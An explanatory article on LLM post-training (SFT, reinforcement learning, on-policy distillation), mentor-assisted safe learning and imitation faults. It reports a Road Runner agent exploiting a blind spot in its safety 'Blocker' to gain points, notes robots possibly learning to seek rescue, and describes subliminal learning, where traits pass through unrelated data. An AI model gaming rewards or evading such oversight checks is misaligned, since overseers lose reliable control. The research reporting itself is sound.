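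Feedback on each token can also locate an error. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. Reinforcement learning would have penalised every token equally.

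A model can sometimes give itself such detailed feedback without a stronger teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model first answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from its code. The same model, with the feedback in its input, then grades each token of the original answer. On a set of programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. When the only feedback was pass or fail, Hübotter and colleagues instead used a successful attempt at the same question as the feedback, and average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The advantage grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of feedback in their input.

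| Method | Who writes the answers | Feedback on each answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a teacher model | Every token | Example answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | The model itself | One score | A reliable check |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Every token | A suitable teacher model |
| Self-distillation from feedback | The model itself | Every token | Informative feedback or a successful attempt |

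### What each method costs

The most striking compute figures come from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures in a table. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and a GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
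|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Unreported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation thus produced higher scores in a tenth of the time. Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own student model, which had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). SFT on 400,000 examples brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 questions then raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier gains, the company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. By its count, distillation took about a ninth as many arithmetic operations as SFT if the examples already existed, and a thirtieth as many if the teacher had to write them.

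None of these comparisons includes the teacher's own training. Thinking Machines Lab's figure for the teacher covers only the computation needed to run it. The 1,800 GPU hours almost certainly exclude training a larger teacher too, since reinforcement learning on the small student alone took ten times as many.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for good strategies, while distillation passes on the strategy that the search found. Like a copier in Rogers' model, the student can skip the search only because another learner has already done it. Distillation therefore saves the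 most computation when a good teacher already exists or when many students can learn from the same one.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, divided the work in this way for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, each with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It then used them as teachers in on-policy distillation, which combined what they had learned in one model. This distillation entirely replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, so trial and error moved to an earlier stage.

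Ordinary SFT can also greatly improve a small model if the teacher is good enough. Thinking Machines Lab cites two older models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that reached 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's earlier R1 model.

### Does SFT only memorise?

In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up an influential comparison as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), Liang, Jin and colleagues tested models on inputs that looked different from the training examples but followed the same rules. SFT on correct expert answers worsened performance on these inputs, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point improved it.

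Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that how well training on examples generalizes depends on how long the training lasts, what the examples contain and how capable the model is. As in earlier studies, one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions made a 14-billion-parameter model much better at mathematics, but it gained little in other subjects and became worse at following instructions. When training continued to eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above those of the original model.

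The table shows how the same model scored after eight passes through different sets of examples.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Checked mathematics solutions with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
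| Full reasoning from a simple number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Training on the number game improved the model's programming and science, although the game contained neither. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned general procedures, such as checking a result or going back after a dead end. Repetition also helped. When they kept the number of training updates the same, the model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0% after one pass through 20,000. Weaker models gained little from the same examples, or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

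These results count strongly against the idea that SFT can only memorise. They do not show that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning, because Ren and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals and not with models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models improved, but they also became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Does learning from examples cause more forgetting?

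Training a model on something new can damage its existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B only on company documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% ordinary chat data reduced the damage. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then reversed most of the remaining damage, bringing the scores to 41% on the company questions and 83% for following instructions.

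Several researchers attribute this forgetting to training on answers that the model did not write. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours the solution to the new task that is closest to the model's existing behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes, whereas an example answer may be very unlike anything the model would have written.

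Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged this explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* by repeating earlier experiments with different settings. The most important was the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. In a test of tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples reduced SFT's score on the new task by only 1.03 percentage points and preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another experiment, previously one of the clearest cases of forgetting, SFT with better settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Much of the forgetting that developers blame on SFT may therefore come from choosing settings only by the score on the new task.

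The choice of method still mattered on one task, answering questions from the American bar examination. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with an on-policy method in which the student writes its own answers and another version of the same model, which can see the example answer, grades them. On science questions, with settings chosen for the best combined result, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while the on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On the bar questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the loss was limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar questions, while the on-policy method could gain 18.5.

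Liang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the remaining difference. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT trains the model to copy this preference, while reinforcement learning rewards all three equally. In a mathematical model, they proved that learning a teacher's style can cause wrong answers on an earlier task even if every example is correct, while reinforcement learning does not harm performance on the earlier task. The proof assumes a learner that is far simpler than a neural network and starts with perfect accuracy and no stylistic preference, so it does not show how large the effect is in practice.

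Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, used it to train copies of Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. On harder competition problems, the copies scored an average of 11.4 points lower than the original model. Student models that learned from these copies by on-policy distillation lost 8.6 points. The researchers classed a test as outside the training range only if at least one copy had lost 3% or more of the original score on it. This favoured tests that showed a loss, but a model can still lose ability on harder problems while learning entirely from its own attempts.

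### When on-policy distillation fails

A teacher with higher scores does not always improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same model family. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly lower than the larger one, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and that teacher. The smaller teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning, so it had something new to teach, while the larger one had learned from the same material as the student.

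Li and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter model as a teacher for the copy that reinforcement learning had improved. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher's scores were slightly higher than the student's had been. Distillation pulls a student towards its teacher's way of reasoning even if the student's own way works better.

Distillation also works poorly if the teacher and student reason too differently. When Li and colleagues compared two teachers of similar ability, the student learned more from the one whose most probable tokens overlapped more with its own. Starting with SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before switching to on-policy distillation helped. Using questions from the teacher's own training also helped, but made the student's answers less varied. Li and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in other questions.

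Another problem is that the teacher has to judge text it would not have written, and its judgement becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over answers that a student had partly written. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at limits of 10,000 and 15,000. This is a serious limitation for agents that work through long tasks.

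Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that a teacher may fail to penalise a student that is stuck repeating itself, because after several repetitions another one is easy to predict. The teacher may also penalise the student wrongly when the two models split the same text into different tokens. Their main remedy compares the models' probabilities for several tokens that are likely under the teacher, instead of only the one the student wrote. When they trained a student on mathematics alone, this remedy raised its average score from 36.4% to 41.7%. Ignoring the mismatched tokens raised it to 40.7%, so most of the gain did not require the main remedy. The difference was larger when training alternated between mathematics and a simulated household task. The main remedy then raised the mathematics score from 34.8% to 41.7%, while ignoring the mismatched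 tokens raised it only to 36.6%.

It is unclear how often developers need this remedy. Li and colleagues found that comparing only the student's token worked about as well as comparing many. But DeepSeek used the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, and reports that the single-token method often makes training unstable.

A more selective approach uses the teacher only to improve reinforcement learning. The method in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards or penalises each answer according to its checked result. If the answer is correct, the method uses the teacher's probabilities to determine which tokens get more of the credit. If it is wrong, the method ignores the teacher, because weighting the penalty in the same way would push the student away from the tokens to which the teacher gives higher probability. With three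 different students, this method scored 1.69 to 4.73 points higher on average than on-policy distillation, which improved quickly at first but then levelled off or declined.

A student can also nearly match its teacher on familiar problems but fall further behind on longer ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations to produce a teacher. A student distilled from this teacher acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17.

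In a more realistic test, Qwen3-8B learned from the larger Qwen3-32B. It reached 99% of the teacher's score on tests similar to its training problems, but on harder tests it ended up about 3 points below its starting score. The loss disappeared when the researchers combined a stronger teacher with a broader range of questions. Training the student to preserve some of its original behaviour during distillation also improved its scores on five of eight tests outside the training range.

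### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

AlphaGo Zero showed that trial and error can create new abilities, but researchers disagree about whether it does so in language models or mainly makes their existing abilities more reliable.

To separate these possibilities, they measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, pass@1 improves greatly, but pass@256 hardly changes. A large rise in pass@256 would instead suggest that the model can now solve problems that it previously could not.

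Cai and colleagues ran this test with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, which supports the view that it mainly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. This agrees with earlier research, which also found that reinforcement learning can make rare solutions disappear.

However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that making a model's most likely outputs even more likely does not reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on hard problems. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, while concentrating the original model's probabilities in this way brought no consistent gain. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever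 it differed from the original model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and produced 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, produced 35% of the improvement.

The original model could thus do most of the reasoning but chose poorly at a few important points. Whether learning to choose better at those points counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define ability. The mixture of the two models also kept more of the original's variety. In 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

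Cai and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In some work, longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve, and studies that checked the reasoning as well as the final answer reached more favourable conclusions. Checking the reasoning matters because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. A high pass@256 may therefore overstate what the original model could do. The negative results also come from fairly small models and may not apply to the much larger training runs at leading companies.

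A few examples can make reinforcement learning more effective. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 points compared with the original models, and scores for a single attempt improved too. As with Physical Intelligence's robots, the examples led to enough successful attempts for reinforcement learning to build on.

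## Can an agent avoid fatal mistakes by asking for help?

Learning by trial and error relies on being able to try again after a mistake. A robot that drops a box can pick it up, but a forager who eats a death cap mushroom may die. An agent that faces potentially fatal mistakes has to find out that an action is dangerous without taking it, and one way is to ask someone who already knows.

### Why the usual guarantees fail

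Trial-and-error learners are usually guaranteed that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. To achieve this, the learner has to try every action that might be the best, as UCB-VI does. The proofs assume that later gains can make up for early losses, either because the environment resets after each attempt or because the learner can always return to where it was.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show what happens without this assumption. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent learns which is which only after choosing, when it can no longer switch. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, the expected regret of a random choice over T steps is about T/2. Some definitions of regret don't count this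 loss, because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

A low average risk is not enough either. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 10,000 steps has almost no chance of surviving them all (about 2 in 10^44). For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per step can be at most about one in a million.

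### When a question is worth its price

A mentor is a demonstrator whom the agent can consult, at a cost, before it acts (not afterwards, as in DAgger). Let p be the chance that the agent's own choice causes a loss L, and let c be the price of a query. If the mentor always prevents the loss, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

If an agent has a 0.1% chance (p) of losing 10,000 units (L) and asking a mentor uses 1 unit (c), asking avoids an expected loss of 10 units. With these values of L and c, the agent should ask whenever p is above 1 in 10,000. If the mentor's advice leads to the same loss with probability m, the agent should ask only when (p − m) × L > c. If m is 0.095%, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.5 units, so it is no longer worthwhile.

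The agent usually doesn't know p, and it can't safely find out by trial. It would need about 30,000 trials without an accident to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000. If p were 1 in 1,000, it would almost certainly have an accident long before then. The agent may not know L or m either. It also needs to know how often it can reuse an answer. If one answer applies to 100 similar situations, asking is worthwhile even when p is just above 1 in a million, but only if the agent can recognise which situations are similar.

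Theorists have therefore looked for substitutes for p that an agent can compute.

### Assuming the worst

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts with a large set of possible models of the world, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as it observes what happens. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

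chosen policy = the π that maximises (the lowest value of V(π, ν) over the covered models ν),

where V is expected future reward. To decide whether to consult the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also does so if its worst-case value is zero.

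Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall to zero. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero. As long as the agent thinks the mentor might do much better, it keeps asking, so it learns what the mentor's policy achieves. Once it can predict that accurately, it can do at least as well itself. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens, so the agent might need help for a very long time.

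The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The designers don't have to describe E, but a program must be able to detect it within the computing limits set for the agent's models. Then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the initial weight of a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E occurs, this model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can count against it in comparison with the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

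The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w(E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is computationally feasible only with a very simple set of models.

### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an imitator that receives no rewards and models the demonstrator instead of the world. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator for help. If one model predicts left 60% of the time and right 40%, and another predicts 90% and 10%, the imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10% of the time and asks 30% of the time.

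The environment never resets, and the demonstrator's behaviour may be random and depend on the whole past. The main assumption is that the true demonstrator is among the models, with initial weight w. If θ(t) is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of actions, and α is the threshold for counting a model as a leading one, then

expected sum of θ(t)³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

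The sum is finite because every leading model must eventually either agree with the demonstrator or drop out of the leading group, and once the models agree, the agent has no reason to ask for help. The bound implies that the number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so 1,000 times as many steps require at most about 100 times as many queries.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, provided the true demonstrator stays among the leading models. This condition holds with probability at least 1 − α/w. However, the bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability P under the demonstrator. When P is very small, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/(ln(1/P))³, so squaring P makes the bound about eight times smaller.

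In a toy test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. Only three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those. The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict this. It is about 2 × 10^50 when the roughly half a million models start with equal weights.

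### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Keeping track of every plausible model is usually impractical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead have the agent measure how far its present situation is from those it has already asked about. The payoff μ at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of surviving all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and

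regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. The key assumption, called local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action for situation x′, the chance of safety changes by at most L × (distance between x and x′), where L is now a constant that limits how quickly advice gets worse with distance.

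This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if queries become rare, worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Suppose that situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and that the right action in each section is independent of the others. An agent that has asked in only 100 sections has to guess in the rest. With L = 1, only about one wrong guess in 40,000 is fatal, but over a million steps the agent guesses wrong nearly half a million times, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

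The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent then runs a standard learning method called Hedge, which reduces the weight of candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before following the policy that Hedge selects, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and asks if not. If n numbers describe each situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

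expected regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and expected queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each can do. Hedge limits the number of mistakes. Asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm, because the agent acts alone only near a situation where the mentor approved the same action. With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give about 100 mistakes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, for a total risk of 1%. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times.

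Survival alone is a modest aim, since an agent could be safe and achieve nothing. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to total reward in environments where some actions permanently close off others. Regret now compares the mentor's reward on the mentor's own path with the agent's reward on its path, so an agent stuck in Hell gets no credit for making the best of it. They proved that

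expected regret ≤ (T + 1) × R,

where R bounds the total extra risk of an irreversible mistake. The reasoning is that one wrong turn can lose at most the reward for all T steps. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step goes to zero. In this version, regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows the share of steps on which the agent would ask according to this formula, again without constants.

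| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so in the worst case a robot that relied on raw images would ask for help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

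### What supervision costs in human hours

In most practical systems, the person decides when to step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* with programs learning three Atari games, and designated certain outcomes in each game as catastrophic. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A second program, the "Blocker", learned to imitate these interventions and then took over from the person.

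In Pong and Space Invaders, programs learning under supervision played well and caused no catastrophes, while unsupervised programs caused more than 10,000 in each game. Large penalties without blocking did not work as well. In Pong, the program repeatedly forgot the penalty for entering the forbidden area and had to enter it again to relearn it.

The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found that it could get killed by waiting in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger. With an improved version, the program died 0.1 times per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 times without supervision.

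Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time required as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, the supervision time was about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). A program that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of continuous watching. A safer learner takes more human time to supervise because the supervisor rarely sees the mistakes the Blocker needs to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated at least a year.

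People could spend less time watching a robot that can detect when it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they can't leave by themselves, such as having pushed an object off the table. If the robots enter such a state, they ask for help. This works when a person can undo the mistake.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make most of the interventions itself. The model monitors a robot arm's progress and, if the arm stalls, steers it towards a promising state from earlier episodes. They tested it on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel.

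| Training method | Successful attempts | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | Not applicable |
| Practice with human interventions | 81% | 34.3% |
| The same, with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| The same, with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

With 20 test attempts per task, the difference between 81% and 88% is seven successes in 100 and could be due to chance. The reduction in human control is more convincing, although the model's recovery targets came from earlier episodes with interventions. Deng and colleagues say that most human effort in such training goes into helping robots that are stuck, not robots in danger, so these figures are weak evidence about preventing irreversible harm. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a human take over as a safety backstop.

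### Mentors who make mistakes

These theorems guarantee safety only relative to the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues respond that if no nearly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application.

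Supervisors also make mistakes when they are only watching. After the first Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robots. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and seldom after a single bad action. Waiting is reasonable when a robot can't find its grip, but this pattern suggests that a person may react too late to a sudden, irreversible mistake. The participants' corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations.

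Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion to explore. The robot gets a bonus for the corrected actions, but a separate estimate of the true reward prevents the bonus from spreading to earlier actions. Otherwise the robot could learn to get into trouble to be rescued. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, a written procedure for operators. Operators complete the task themselves in the first three to five attempts, then often leave the robot to explore within safety limits, and give another full demonstration after five failures in a row. In practice, they could not follow it strictly.

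Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise that an unfamiliar series of actions will end in disaster, even if that person would never take those actions. They give this as a reason to have the mentor act instead of only watching for danger.

### Situations that only look familiar

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations is in danger when a new situation looks like an old one, as happened to many of the people poisoned by mushrooms in California. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, and acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem.

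They reply that similarity need not mean similar appearance. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a good description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs only a way to tell how close a situation is to earlier ones, not the description itself. But its judgment of closeness has to reflect the danger, which an inexperienced agent knows least about. The Bayesian agents avoid measuring distance, but one of their models must be true, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is human.

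### Doing better than the mentor, or without one

An agent that only imitates its mentor cannot outperform the mentor, but Cohen and Hutter show that a pessimistic agent can. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half of the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, so it improves mainly by choosing better among the actions the mentor might take. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can even approach the best possible reward if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. The proof requires a finite number of situations and hypotheses about the world.

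When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act on inputs that look unfamiliar, as in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025). If inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, this can make average regret fall towards zero, though the guarantee is useful mainly when a few numbers describe each input. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to start exploring, and Plaut proved that no method can succeed. Declining must also be safe, as it is for a forager who leaves a mushroom in the ground but not for a car in moving traffic.

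## Which faults come from copying, and which from trial and error?

An agent that copies a safe mentor, and asks for help when unsure, can be nearly as safe as the mentor. Results like this support the common view that imitation is safer than training a machine to pursue reward, which it may earn in ways nobody intended. But copying also has faults, and some of them can't be seen in the demonstrations.

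### Relying on the wrong cue

An imitator may rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it, a fault known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on instead of learning to brake for pedestrians.

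Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 images, for 20 images at a time, and each image includes a light that shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of every 200 images, when braking starts and when it stops, so it matches the driver 99% of the time. On the road, a program that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

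To test for this fault, de Haan and colleagues gave programs the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Programs with this input needed many more demonstrations to match programs without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the program given the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when it played. A designer who checked only these predictions would therefore choose the worse program.

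Their remedy adds a small amount of trial and error to imitation. It trains one network to act on any subset of the available information, then tries out subsets to see which earn the most reward. For a simulated hopping robot, that information was 14 numbers, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 subsets. The method avoids trying them all by estimating how much each number contributes. In both control tasks it found the right subset and nearly closed the gap within tens of attempts. It also worked well in two of the three games.

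A second version queried the demonstrator for an action wherever the subsets led to different ones. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger in the control tasks but did not work in the Atari games.

Later remedies need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for imitators that repeat their previous action, and it needs no practice during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation to identify misleading cues, and its method performed almost as well as a manually corrected program on two simple tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked.

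The way people set up a demonstration can also create misleading cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person shows a robot how to make coffee, and the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Like a child who copies useless steps on a puzzle box, it cannot tell from the demonstrations which details matter.

### Acting without the demonstrator's knowledge

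An imitator can also go wrong because it lacks information the demonstrator had. Suppose a forager knows which of two paths leads to mushrooms each day. The forager takes each path half the time and never needs to turn back. A robot that copies recordings of these trips, without knowing what the forager knows, picks a path at random and never turns back, so it comes home with nothing half the time, however many recordings it has.

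A robot learning by trial and error could discover that it gathers more if it looks for mushrooms along the way and turns back when there are none. If turning back reduces the day's harvest by a quarter, this robot averages seven eighths of a basket, compared with half a basket for the imitator.

The imitator also learns to treat its own choice of path as evidence that the path leads to mushrooms. The chosen path did so in every recording, so a program trained to predict what comes next expects mushrooms on whichever path it takes. Language models may learn a similar habit from example answers written by experts, who generally know the dates they give. A model that does not know the date can match the example only by giving some date with equal confidence, so the training may teach it to guess.

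To avoid these faults, the learner needs the missing information (such as the longer memory that helped Zeng and colleagues' robots), practice, or a demonstrator who shows what to do without that information.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from examples that seem unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

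Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After discarding outputs that contained anything but numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

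Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. The teacher's preference slightly changes the numbers it produces. Since the same parameters affect both the numbers a model writes and what it says about animals, training the student to match the teacher's numbers can also move its preferences towards the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the test differed from those used in training. It also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small added set.

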